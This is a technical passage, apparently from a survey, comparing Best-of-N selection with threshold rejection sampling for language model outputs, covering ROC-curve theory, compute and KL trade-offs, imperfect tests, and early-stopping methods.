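Huang and colleagues tested their method on three sets of questions, with Phi-3-Mini as the generator and N = 8,192. On GSM8K, Best-of-N with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, Best-of-N gained 13.1% and their method 12.4%. Many of the differences across the three sets were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured their method, because they used the best β for each case but kept N fixed at 8,192 for Best-of-N. They suspect that right-or-wrong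 grading narrows the gap, since their theory predicts that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that Best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as N grows. It proposes another cautious selection rule, whose accuracy kept improving with N.

### The ceiling set by imperfect tests

A pass-or-fail test gives every passing answer the same score, so accuracy on a single prompt doesn't fall as N grows. It levels off at the fraction of passing answers that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured this ceiling for programs written by language models. They drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, both sets of short programming problems. As in Iyengar's replication, they scored programs with the original tests and used the extended tests to determine which were correct.

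For several weaker models, the ceiling on accuracy was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not match it with any number of samples. This was largely due to a subset of tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts, K, are worthwhile if wrong programs do harm. A correct accepted program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best K was at most 5 for all four models compared, even though the score did not count the compute used.

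This finite optimum comes from mixing tasks of different difficulty. On a single task, the expected reward is the chance that some program passes within K attempts, multiplied by the average value of a passing program, which doesn't depend on K. With a penalty of 4, that average value is positive if precision is above 80%, so more attempts always help, and negative if precision is lower. Most easy tasks have a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where passing programs are more often wrong.

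Suppose that 90% of programs for an easy task pass, and 99% of those are correct, while 10% of programs for a hard task pass, and 50% of those are correct. The average reward over the two tasks is 0.35 at K = 1, 0.33 at K = 2 and −0.01 at K = 10. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with K for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

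The ceiling also varies between subjects for the same scorer. Iyengar analysed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weaker scorers into one. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% of the time at N = 4 and 93% at N = 64. An answer chosen at random from those that language-model judges accepted was right about 81% of the time.

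On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct about 43% of the time. Choosing among answers that a single judge call had accepted gave an accuracy of 46–49%. The methods differ in both scorer and selection rule, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the lower accuracy.

### Predicting large N from small N

Dorner and colleagues argue that accuracy at small N generally doesn't determine its limit as N grows. In threshold rejection, every threshold that needs at most B draws on average accepts at least a share 1/B of all samples. Measuring accuracy at these thresholds therefore gives no information about how the scorer ranks samples within the top 1/B. As the threshold rises further, accuracy ends at 1 if the highest-scoring samples are all correct and at 0 if they are all wrong. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't decline,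 but if it was still rising at B, it could either level off permanently or eventually rise to 1.

Best-of-N accuracy at each N depends on the whole ROC curve, including the very top of the ranking. Suppose we change which answers are correct only within the top share δ of the ranking. By the N-fold cap, Best-of-N returns a sample from that share with probability at most N·δ, so the change alters accuracy by at most N·δ, as Gui and colleagues also prove. If δ is small enough, the change is undetectable at every N tested so far, even though it completely determines the limit of accuracy as N grows.

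If the top-scoring 0.1% of samples in the running example were all correct or all wrong, accuracy at N = 8 would change by less than one percentage point, but the limit would move from 63% to 100% or 0%. A batch has an even chance of containing one of these samples only when N reaches about 693. Requiring the ROC curve to be concave rules out a limit of 0% but not 100%, so accuracy at small N still gives no useful upper bound on the limit.

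Dorner and colleagues saw a mild version of this with real scorers. On one GSM8K question, with a small Qwen3 generator, Best-of-N accuracy was almost identical across several scorers up to N = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, scorers with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed equally well at low compute, but the larger one was better at higher compute.

The theorem describes the worst case, and forecasts can still succeed when scorers behave regularly. Gao and colleagues chose their curve using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it continued to fit. Iyengar measured forecast errors more widely, using a small labelled set of samples for each task. One forecast used the exact accuracy formulas, with estimates of task difficulty and scorer errors. The other was a power law, a simple curve fitted to the early results. The table gives the average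 error in percentage points beyond the labelled samples:

| What was forecast | Largest N | Exact formulas | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a simulated scorer, mathematics and code | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Accuracy with real tests, CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy with real tests, HumanEval | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy with a score threshold, SWE-bench | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
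| Accuracy of the highest-scoring answer, SWE-bench | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Coverage, mathematics and code | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Coverage, pool of 175 SWE-bench systems | 167 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The formulas did better than the power law where false positives limit accuracy, because a power law fitted to early gains keeps predicting growth after accuracy has levelled off. The power law did slightly better on coverage, which no scorer limits, although the difference for the pool of systems was not statistically significant.

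The power law also did better in the only test of true Best-of-N selection, which picked the highest-scoring answer on SWE-bench. That test stops at N = 16, so it provides little evidence about errors confined to the top 1% of scores. Even over this short range, the forecast depended heavily on the assumed shape of the upper tail. At N = 16, Iyengar's formula predicted an accuracy 2.4 points too high with tails taken from the data, and 7.4 points too low with normal tails.

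## Accepting or rejecting samples at the same compute

If threshold rejection accepts a share s of all samples, it draws 1/s samples on average, so it has the same expected compute as Best-of-N when s = 1/N. Dorner and colleagues prove that threshold rejection is then at least as accurate as Best-of-N if the scorer's ROC curve is concave. If the curve isn't concave, Best-of-N can be more accurate. Best-of-N also has a higher average score when the two methods are compared at the same distance from the generator instead of the same number of samples.

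### Accuracy and cost of a threshold

The accuracy of threshold rejection is its precision, πT/s, where s = πT + (1−π)F. If C is the average number of draws, 1/s, this becomes

accuracy = C·π·T.

A stricter threshold raises C and lowers T. If the ROC curve is concave, a stricter threshold never lowers T/F, so accuracy never falls as C rises.

The average number of draws depends on the share of samples the scorer accepts, whether or not they are correct. A perfect scorer accepts exactly the correct samples, so it needs 1/π draws on average, where π is the probability that a sample is correct. A scorer that wrongly rejects many correct samples can need more. When Mukherjee and colleagues generated samples with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average levelled off at about six draws with a ground-truth verifier and about eight with an imperfect verifier that accepted fewer answers.

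In the running example (π = 0.3, T = 0.8, F = 0.2), accepting only high scores takes 2.63 draws and gives an accuracy of 0.632. Accepting a random fraction of the low scores as well gives cheaper versions, whose accuracy lies on a straight line:

accuracy = 0.097 + 0.203·C, for C between 1 and 2.63.

To average two draws per accepted sample, the procedure must accept half of all samples. It accepts all the high-scoring samples, which are 38% of the total, and enough low-scoring ones to make up the other 12%. Out of 100 samples it accepts 50, of which 24 are high-scoring and correct and about 1.16 are low-scoring and correct. Its accuracy is therefore 25.16/50, or 0.503, compared with 0.426 for Best-of-2.

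No threshold in this example costs more than 2.63 draws. To continue the comparison at larger N, we can make the procedure reject some high-scoring samples at random, which uses more draws and leaves the accuracy at 0.632:

| Average draws | Threshold rejection | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.426 |
| 3 | 0.632 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.632 | 0.553 |
| 8 | 0.632 | 0.620 |
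| 16 | 0.632 | 0.631 |

Best-of-N needs three samples to match the accuracy that threshold rejection achieves with two. Its accuracy approaches 0.632 as N grows but never reaches it, whereas threshold rejection reaches 0.632 with an average of 2.63 draws. Since nobody would reject good samples at random in practice, threshold rejection actually saves about five draws per answer compared with best-of-N at N = 8, and it is slightly more accurate.

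### The first extra draws

Dorner and colleagues also calculate how fast accuracy rises when the threshold is so low that it rejects only a few samples. If t is the slope of the ROC curve at its upper right end, accuracy rises with each additional expected draw at the rate

π(1−π)(1−t) / (1−π+πt).

In the running example, t is 0.25 and the rate is 0.203, as in the straight line above. The rate reaches its maximum, π, when t is zero and the lowest-scoring samples are all incorrect. Going from one sample to two with Best-of-N raises accuracy by at most π(1−π), even with a perfect scorer. At π = 0.3, these limits are 30 and 21 percentage points.

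With a perfect scorer, threshold rejection that averages N draws has an accuracy of N·π, up to a maximum of 1. At π = 0.3 and an average of three draws, its accuracy is 90%, compared with 66% coverage for three samples. Best-of-N cannot exceed coverage, but threshold rejection can at the same average number of draws, because it stops as soon as it draws a correct sample and can use the saved draws on runs whose early samples are wrong.

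Two scorers with the same AUROC always give the same accuracy with Best-of-2. This isn't true of threshold rejection at two draws, as the three two-valued scorers with an AUROC of 0.8 show at π = 0.3:

| Scorer | Best-of-2 | Rejection, 2 draws | Best-of-4 | Rejection, 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.426 | 0.503 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| Never accepts an incorrect sample | 0.426 | 0.454 | 0.614 | 0.761 |
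| Never rejects a correct sample | 0.426 | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.517 |

Threshold rejection uses a single point on the ROC curve, and the compute budget determines which point. With a budget of two draws, it rejects half the samples, so it benefits most from a scorer that reliably identifies bad answers. With four draws, it rejects three-quarters of them, so a scorer that reliably identifies good answers works better.

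### Why the fixed threshold wins on a concave curve

Best-of-N selects a given sample if it scores higher than the other N−1, so the highest score among those others acts as its threshold. Let V be the quantile of that threshold. V is the largest of N−1 uniform random numbers, so its average is 1 − 1/N.

Let G(v) be the probability that a single sample is correct and lies above quantile v. A given sample in the batch is correct and wins with probability E[G(V)], where E stands for the average over V. Any of the N samples could be the winner, so

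Best-of-N accuracy = N·E[G(V)].

Threshold rejection with N expected draws accepts samples above the quantile 1 − 1/N. A single sample is correct and accepted with probability G(1 − 1/N), and dividing by the acceptance rate 1/N gives

threshold rejection accuracy = N·G(1 − 1/N).

The two expressions differ only in the threshold, which is random for best-of-N and fixed at the average of those random values for threshold rejection.

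The shape of G decides which is larger. Raising v slightly excludes the samples at that quantile, so G falls at a rate equal to their chance of being correct. If a higher score never makes correctness less likely, which is the same as a concave ROC curve, then G falls faster and faster as v rises. That makes G a concave function. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function over a random input is at most its value at the average input, so

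E[G(V)] ≤ G(1 − 1/N).

Multiplying both sides by N proves the theorem. Dorner and colleagues apply the same inequality to the incorrect samples instead. On a concave ROC curve, the false positive rate is a convex function of the share of samples rejected, so a varying threshold accepts more incorrect samples on average than a fixed one.

In the running example at N = 2, V is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the fixed threshold is 0.5. The thresholds 0.2 and 0.8 have the same average. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 admits 30 more of every 100 samples, of which about 3 are correct. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 excludes 30, of which about 12.5 are correct. The loss occurs because the lenient runs gain far fewer correct samples than the strict runs lose.

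A Best-of-N user cannot control how good the other answers in a batch are. If the rest are poor, Best-of-N returns a mediocre answer where threshold rejection would have sampled again. If several are good, Best-of-N still generates the full batch and discards all but one of them, while threshold rejection would have returned the first good answer and saved the remaining compute.

If the curve is concave and N is at least 2, best-of-N and threshold rejection are equally accurate only when samples are equally likely to be correct at every score. Threshold rejection is therefore strictly more accurate for any useful scorer with a concave curve, though the difference may be too small to measure.

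### How large the advantage can be

The same quantities limit how much Best-of-N can lose. A batch of N contains at least one sample from the top 1/N of scores with probability 1 − (1−1/N)^N, and Best-of-N then returns a sample from that range. Within the range it favours higher scores, which on a concave curve are at least as likely to be correct, so in those batches it is at least as accurate as threshold rejection. Over all batches,

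Best-of-N accuracy ≥ [1 − (1−1/N)^N] × threshold rejection accuracy.

The factor in brackets is 0.75 at N = 2 and 0.68 at N = 4, and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. Best-of-N is therefore always at least 63% as accurate as threshold rejection with the same expected compute. The worst case is a perfect scorer on a prompt with π = 1/N. Threshold rejection is then always right, but Best-of-N fails whenever its batch contains no correct sample, which happens in nearly 37% of batches when N is large.

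In most of the examples so far, the advantage shrinks at large N because the relevant part of the ROC curve moves closer to the origin, where a smooth curve is almost straight. Samples in that range are all about equally likely to be correct, so it makes little difference where among them the threshold falls, and both procedures approach the same limit. This happens even though the random threshold becomes less steady in relative terms. The share of samples that would beat it, 1 − V, averages 1/N, and its standard deviation rises from 77% of that average at N = 4 to 94% at N = 16.

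### No other procedure does better

The argument from Jensen's inequality applies to two particular procedures. A more general argument covers every procedure that draws samples one at a time, decides when to stop based on the samples so far, and returns one of them. Such a procedure might lower its threshold after a run of bad samples, or return the best of five samples, stopping early if one is outstanding. Best-of-N is also such a procedure, with the number of samples fixed in advance.

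Suppose that a procedure draws N samples on average and that the generator produces an output y with probability p.

1. Each new draw is y with probability p, whatever the earlier draws were. By Wald's identity, which multiplies the average number of draws by the average contribution of each, the procedure draws y an average of N·p times.
2. The procedure can return y only if it has drawn y at least once.
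3. The probability of drawing y at least once is no greater than the average number of times the procedure draws it.

The procedure therefore returns y with probability at most N·p. This extends the N-fold cap on Best-of-N to procedures that make a random number of draws, and the bound also holds for any set of outputs.

Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove the equivalent result for samplers that return the last sample they draw, as threshold rejection does. If the target distribution makes some output M times as likely as the original distribution does, such a sampler needs at least M draws on average. They study data compression, in which a sender and receiver share a list of random samples and the sender transmits only the position of the accepted one. The argument above, which counts how often y appears, also covers Best-of-N, which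 often returns a sample drawn before the last one.

The expected score is highest when the highest-scoring outputs get as much probability as the cap allows, which is N times their original probability. The outputs with the top 1/N of scores then have all the probability. Any other distribution leaves some probability below that range and some room under the cap within it, so moving probability into the range would raise the expected score. Threshold rejection with s = 1/N produces exactly the best distribution.

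If the ROC curve is concave, the chance of being correct never falls as the score rises. The same threshold then maximises accuracy among all procedures that use only the scores. This again gives the theorem of Dorner and colleagues as a special case. If the curve isn't concave, the most accurate procedure accepts the 1/N of samples that are most likely to be correct, even if other samples score higher.

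*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) finds that the classical rejection method is still essentially optimal when a sampler has to match its target distribution only approximately, so more complicated samplers offer little improvement.

All of this applies to the average number of draws. Plain threshold rejection can't be used if each run has a hard limit on draws, because a single run may need many more than N.

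### Equal distance from the generator

The procedures can be compared fairly at the same number of samples, but someone who wants to preserve the generator's other qualities may prefer to compare them at the same KL divergence from the generator.

Beirami and colleagues, who call threshold rejection "rewind-and-repeat", derive its KL divergence and win rate. The procedure multiplies the probability of every acceptable output by 1/s, so the KL divergence is log(1/s). A fresh sample from the generator falls below the threshold with probability 1−s and loses to the returned sample. Otherwise, it has the same distribution as the returned sample and wins half the time. The win rate is therefore 1 − s/2, which for continuous scores is also the average score quantile of the returned sample.

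For N = 16 and continuous scores, there are several ways to match the two procedures:

| Procedure | Average draws | KL divergence (nats) | Average quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| Threshold rejection, same draws | 16 | 2.77 | 0.969 |
| Threshold rejection, same quantile | 8.5 | 2.14 | 0.941 |
| Threshold rejection, same KL divergence | 6.3 | 1.84 | 0.920 |

With the same number of draws, threshold rejection's average quantile is about half as far from 1 as Best-of-16's. Threshold rejection needs (N+1)/2 draws to match Best-of-N's average quantile, which is about half as many as Best-of-N uses. At equal KL divergence, Best-of-N has the higher average quantile but uses more samples, about 2.5 times as many when N = 16. This ratio approaches e (about 2.7) as N grows.

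Best-of-N has a higher win rate than threshold rejection at equal KL divergence because it raises the probability of an output gradually as the score rises. Threshold rejection raises the probability of every output above its threshold by the same factor and removes every output below it. Beirami and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence for a generator with three outputs and for one with many improbable outputs. In both cases Best-of-N came close to the best possible trade-off, and threshold rejection did worse. They conclude that Best-of-N is better for a given KL divergence and threshold rejection is better for a given amount of compute. They leave open how best to balance win rate, KL divergence and compute.

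The number of draws in each run can also be used to estimate the KL divergence of threshold rejection, log(1/s), when the acceptance probability s is unknown. If a run stops at draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(M−1) is an unbiased estimate of log(1/s), where the sum is zero if M = 1. For example, a run that stops at the fourth draw gives an estimate of 1.83 nats. Single estimates vary widely, so the user has to average them over many runs.

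When answers are either right or wrong and the ROC curve is concave, selecting more strongly for high scores doesn't reduce accuracy, so the number of samples usually matters more than the KL divergence.

### Pass-or-fail scorers

Best-of-N's advantage at equal KL divergence disappears when the scorer gives only two scores, because the output distribution then depends only on the probability of returning a high-scoring sample. In the running example, this probability is 0.616 for Best-of-2. Threshold rejection can match it by accepting every high-scoring sample and the right fraction of low-scoring ones. It then has the same output distribution as Best-of-2, and so the same accuracy and KL divergence, but needs an average of only 1.62 draws. It reproduces Best-of-4 with 2.24 draws and Best-of-8 with 2.57.

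This helps explain a result that seems to contradict Beirami and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that rejection methods are better when the output must stay close to the generator, and that Best-of-N is better when the output may move further away. Their verifiers only pass or fail an answer, so Best-of-N cannot benefit from finer distinctions among passing answers.

They also measure distance differently. They limit the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over returned outputs. For plain threshold rejection, this average is 1/s. With continuous scores and 16 draws, it would be 16 for threshold rejection and 8.3 for Best-of-16.

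If the limit is below 1/s, plain threshold rejection exceeds it. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore propose a version that also accepts a random fraction of failing answers, just enough to stay within the limit. Because it accepts more answers, this version needs fewer draws. The user needs to know s to choose the fraction, but s is rarely available in practice. When Mukherjee and colleagues tried different assumed values of s, the reward changed.

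### When the curve is not concave

The three-bin example from the previous section breaks the concavity condition, because the top-scoring 5% of samples are all wrong. Matching the number of draws gives:

| Average draws | Threshold rejection | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.26 |

Threshold rejection is more accurate than best-of-N up to N = 6 and less accurate from N = 7. At 20 draws, it accepts only samples from the top bin, which are always wrong. In 36% of batches, best-of-20 draws no top-bin sample and almost always returns one from the middle bin instead. The variation in best-of-N's threshold lowers accuracy on a concave curve, but here it raises accuracy.

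The comparison requires threshold rejection to use its whole budget, even though a threshold that needs fewer draws would be more accurate. Accepting the middle and top bins takes 2.63 draws and has an accuracy of 0.632, compared with a peak of 0.505 for Best-of-N over all N. Accepting only the middle bin takes 3.03 draws and raises accuracy to 0.727. This rule is not a threshold, but it follows from the general argument once we know which scores go with correct answers.

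For any scorer, whether or not its curve is concave, some fixed threshold is at least as accurate as Best-of-N. Best-of-N is equivalent to threshold rejection with the runner-up's score as a random threshold, so its accuracy is an average of the accuracies at many thresholds, and at least one of them must be as high as the average. However, that threshold may need more than N draws, and finding it requires samples whose correctness is known. Someone who sets a strict threshold without checking its accuracy could get the result in the last row of the table.

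Concavity is a sufficient condition, so the result can still hold if the curve is slightly irregular. In the three-bin example, the scorer's highest scores are completely misleading, but threshold rejection still does better at small N because its threshold is then low enough to accept the whole top bin and most or all of the middle one.

### Experiments on single questions

Dorner and colleagues tested their predictions with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and scorers. They gave the generators five worked examples before each question, sampled answers at temperature 1, and switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode. For a few questions from the GSM8K test set, they sampled and scored 1,000 answers per question. They normally averaged five marks to score an answer, but used only one in several of the single-question tests.

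They estimated the ROC curve from the 1,000 scored answers and used the formulas to predict each procedure's accuracy. They then simulated both procedures by drawing repeatedly from the same answers. The simulated accuracies closely matched the predictions for all the models and questions they report. In one case the relative error was noticeable, but the absolute error stayed below one percentage point.

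This agreement confirms that the formulas work for real, coarse scores with many ties. The predictions and the simulations used the same answers, so the agreement doesn't show that a ROC curve measured on one set of answers predicts accuracy on another.

For one of the questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers, and either the same model or a much larger Llama 4 model gave each answer a single score. With either scorer, threshold rejection was consistently more accurate than Best-of-N for the same number of samples. This was true even for the smaller scorer, whose ROC curve was not fully concave and so did not meet the theorem's condition.

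On another question, with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the generator, the accuracy of threshold rejection at first rose along the same straight line with every scorer. The scorers' ROC curves were nearly flat at their upper right end, so the lowest-scoring answers were almost all wrong. Rejecting those answers raises accuracy by about π per additional draw, whichever scorer is used. The scorers differed only at stricter thresholds.

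Even the strictest threshold, which accepts only answers with a perfect score, often took just a few draws. To simulate larger budgets, Dorner and colleagues rejected some perfect-scoring answers at random, as in the table for the running example. Threshold rejection is therefore wasting samples at the flat right-hand ends of their curves, and a real user would stop where the curve becomes flat.

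The choice of questions also limits what these tests show. The additional questions in the appendix are the first ones that the small Qwen3 model answered incorrectly, so the selection leans towards hard problems. The Llama generator answered one of them correctly only 6.7% of the time.

### Experiments on whole test sets

To see whether the advantage holds over many questions, Dorner and colleagues ran both procedures on the whole GSM8K test set and on MATH-500. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the answers, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters scored them. They compared average accuracy at the same average number of samples. If threshold rejection had accepted nothing after 25 draws, it stopped, and they counted the answer as wrong.

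On both datasets, threshold rejection was more accurate than Best-of-N when the average number of samples was small, but the two were about equally accurate at higher compute. The threshold curves here were not extended with random rejection, so each ends at the strictest threshold. Best-of-N needed more samples to reach about the same accuracy as that threshold, as in the running example.

The 25-draw rule slightly disadvantaged threshold rejection, because a practical version would return the highest-scoring of the 25 samples, which would sometimes be correct.

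The test-set results also fall outside the theorem, which compares the procedures on one prompt with the same expected number of draws. These experiments used a single threshold for every question and matched only the average number of draws over the dataset. Threshold rejection therefore used more samples on questions whose answers tended to score low and fewer on the rest, while Best-of-N used N on each. The measured advantage combines the benefit of a fixed threshold on each question with the effect of dividing samples unevenly between questions, and the experiments don't separate the two.

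## Deadlines, unknown thresholds and early stopping

On a concave ROC curve, threshold rejection is at least as accurate as Best-of-N for the same average number of draws. In practice, though, a single run of threshold rejection can take several times the average number of draws, and the user first has to find the threshold that produces the intended average.

### The spread in the number of draws

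With s = 1/N, threshold rejection needs more than N draws with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, and more than 3N draws about 5% of the time. At N = 16, half of runs stop within 11 draws, 36% need more than 16, and about 1% need more than 71. The standard deviation is 15.5 draws, almost as large as the average of 16.

Because draws are independent, past rejections don't bring a run any closer to finishing. With N = 16, a run that has already rejected 16 samples still needs another 16 on average. For 95% of runs to finish, a service must therefore allow about 3N draws per run.

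### Waiting time and batches

Best-of-N can run all its draws in parallel, but it has to wait for the slowest one to finish. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) lists this among the reasons larger batches take longer. Some draws may also have to queue if the server is busy.

In threshold rejection, drawing b samples at once and stopping after the first batch that contains an acceptable one can shorten the wait. This takes b/(1 − (1−s)^b) draws on average. The table gives the waiting time in multiples of the average time for one answer, assuming s = 1/16, enough capacity to run each batch in parallel, and exponentially distributed answer times.

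| Procedure | Average draws | Average rounds | Average waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rejection, one at a time | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Threshold rejection, batches of 4 | 17.6 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| Threshold rejection, batches of 8 | 19.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Threshold rejection, batches of 16 | 24.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 1 | 3.4 |

Batches of eight cut the waiting time by more than half but use 24% more draws. The output distribution stays the same if the procedure picks at random among the acceptable samples in the last batch. With batches of 16, picking the highest-scoring one instead raises the average score quantile from 0.969 to 0.974, which Best-of-N would need about 37 draws to match. Returning whichever acceptable answer finishes first would save more time, but it would favour short answers.

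Batched rejection is also optimal in a standard model of search costs. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) includes a fixed setup cost for each batch and a cost for each draw, and proves that, when draws are repeatable, an optimal policy repeats one fixed batch until its best score passes a threshold.

### Finding the threshold for a prompt

Threshold rejection averages N draws on a prompt only if the threshold is at the 1 − 1/N quantile of that prompt's scores. A single raw-score threshold won't achieve this on every prompt, because reward models give much higher scores to responses on some prompts than on others.

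One solution is to run a pilot that draws K samples and sets the threshold at the j-th highest score. For continuous scores, the resulting acceptance rate has a Beta(j, K+1−j) distribution, and later runs take K/(j−1) draws on average. With K = 160 and j = 11, the average across pilots is 16 draws, but the threshold from any one pilot could easily need an average of anywhere from 10 to 25. The pilot uses as many samples as ten Best-of-16 answers, so it is worthwhile only if many users will ask the same question. Anyone who wants a single answer could return the best of the 160.

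Smaller pilots are much less reliable. If the threshold is the highest of 15 pilot scores, the acceptance rate is 1/16 on average, but the average number of later draws is infinite because the threshold is occasionally so high that almost no draw beats it. Using the second-highest of N pilot scores as the threshold gives exactly the Best-of-N distribution and takes an average of N later draws per answer, as an earlier section showed. The error in the threshold then cancels the whole advantage of threshold rejection, even before counting the pilot's draws.

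If s varies between prompts, the average score quantile is 1 − E[s]/2 and the average number of draws is E[1/s]. Suppose we aim for 16 draws, but half the thresholds accept twice as many samples as intended and the others accept half as many as intended. We then use 20 draws on average and reach an average quantile of 0.961, still above the 0.952 of Best-of-20. For large N, threshold rejection's advantage over Best-of-N in average score disappears when the errors reach a factor of about 2.4 in each direction.

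Estimating the threshold during the run, from the same samples that might be returned, avoids a separate pilot, but a few scores give little information about the top of the distribution. Jacobson and colleagues tested six ways of estimating the quantile of the best sample in a batch. After correction for bias, the most accurate had a typical error of 0.053 with 15 samples and 0.014 with 60. Always guessing N/(N+1), without looking at the scores, would give errors of about 0.059 and 0.016.

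Finding a threshold with a given *precision* is harder because it requires samples labelled as correct or incorrect. If s = 1/16, about ten samples in a labelled pilot of 160 will pass the threshold. If the true precision is 63%, an estimate from those ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) collects labels over time. Its method accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to a reliable but costly oracle. It uses each label to adjust the thresholds. It also sends the oracle some answers that it would otherwise have accepted, because labels from the uncertain range alone would never show that the upper threshold is too lenient.

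### What to return when a run reaches its limit

Capping the number of draws solves the deadline problem but requires a rule for runs in which no sample passes. The procedure can either abstain or return the highest-scoring sample from the run.

With abstention and a cap of N draws, the share of prompts answered correctly is the precision times 1 − (1−s)^N, as Iyengar also proves. The average number of draws is [1 − (1−s)^N]/s. In the running example (π = 0.3, T = 0.8, F = 0.2), with a threshold that accepts only high scores and a cap of four draws, 85.2% of runs return an answer, and 63.2% of those answers are correct. So 53.8% of runs return a correct answer, and the average run takes 2.24 draws.

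Falling back on the best sample raises this to 55.3%, exactly the accuracy of Best-of-4. Both procedures return a random high-scoring sample if any of the four would score high, and a low-scoring one otherwise. For every pass-or-fail scorer and every N, the capped procedure has the same output distribution as Best-of-N, but it stops once more draws can't improve the score. The uncapped version in the previous section also needed 2.24 draws, so the hard limit adds no draws here.

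Only 9.7% of the fallback answers are correct, so abstaining at the cap is better if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses more than about 0.11 points.

With continuous scores, stopping early does sacrifice some quality. Take a threshold at quantile 0.9 and a cap of 16. In 81.5% of runs a sample passes, and its average quantile is 0.95. In the other 18.5%, the procedure returns the best of 16 samples that all fell below 0.9, and this has an average quantile of 0.9 × 16/17, or 0.847. The overall average is 0.931, after 8.1 draws. Best-of-8 has an average of 0.889 and Best-of-16 has 0.941. Other thresholds with the same cap give:

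| Threshold quantile | Runs in which no sample passes | Average draws | Average quantile | N at which Best-of-N matches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3% | 4.9 | 0.896 | 8.6 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 8.1 | 0.931 | 13.5 |
| 0.95 | 44% | 11.2 | 0.939 | 15.5 |
| No early stopping (Best-of-16) | – | 16 | 0.941 | 16 |

The threshold of 0.95 uses 30% fewer draws than Best-of-16, and its average quantile is only 0.002 lower. Without a cap, threshold rejection that averages 8.1 draws would reach an average quantile of 0.939, so at that budget the cap lowers the average quantile by less than 0.01.

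The capped procedure also keeps its advantage in accuracy when the ROC curve is concave. Let M be its average number of draws. For a quantile u below the threshold, the probability that it returns a sample no higher than u is u^N, which is at most the Best-of-M probability, u^M. Above the threshold, the probability is 1 − M(1−u). This is the tangent to the convex curve u^M at u = 1, so it is also at most u^M. The capped procedure is therefore at least as likely as Best-of-M to return a sample above any given quantile. With a concave ROC curve, a higher score never makes correctness less likely, so the capped procedure is also at least as accurate.

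A more elaborate rule, such as lowering the threshold as the cap approaches, would not improve the average quantile. This follows from a result the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979 about *Pandora's box*, a problem in which opening each box costs something and reveals a random prize. The searcher keeps the best prize found. When the boxes are identical, the best strategy is to continue until a prize exceeds a fixed threshold or the boxes run out, and then take the best one. The threshold τ is the value at which the expected improvement from one more box equals its cost c:

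E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c.

For score quantiles, the left side is (1−τ)²/2, so τ = 0.9 is the right threshold when the penalty per draw is 0.005 on the quantile scale. No other rule with at most 16 draws and the same average of 8.1 draws reaches a higher average quantile.

### Published methods that stop early

Dorner and colleagues end their paper by calling for hybrids that combine the convenience of Best-of-N with the efficiency of threshold rejection. Several such methods exist, and they differ in what they stop.

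Speculative rejection, introduced by Hanshi Sun and colleagues in 2024, generates many answers in parallel, uses scores of the unfinished text to predict which will turn out badly, and stops generating those. Stopping half of 16 equally long answers at their midpoint, for example, would reduce the text generated by 25%. However, the method may discard a good answer that has a weak beginning. Jacobson and colleagues note that such pruning could be combined with a rule that decides how many answers to draw.

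*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies Weitzman's rule when the score distribution is unknown. After a minimum number of draws, the algorithm takes the scores above the median, exponentiates them and fits an exponential distribution to this upper tail. It uses the fit to estimate the threshold τ, deliberately aiming high to guard against stopping too soon on the basis of a few scores. It updates the estimate after every draw and stops when the best sample exceeds it.

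Their tests used 200 chatbot prompts, four generators and two reward models, with 960 stored answers for each combination. With the same average number of draws, the adaptive method's best score beat Best-of-N's in more than 54% of comparisons for most of the cost settings, counting ties as half. The adaptive method needed 15–35% fewer draws to reach the same quality, with a larger reduction at higher quality targets. Quality here is an estimate, based on the reward model, of how acceptable an answer is compared with one at the 99th percentile for its prompt. Answers above that percentile all count as equally good, and the tests didn't measure correctness.

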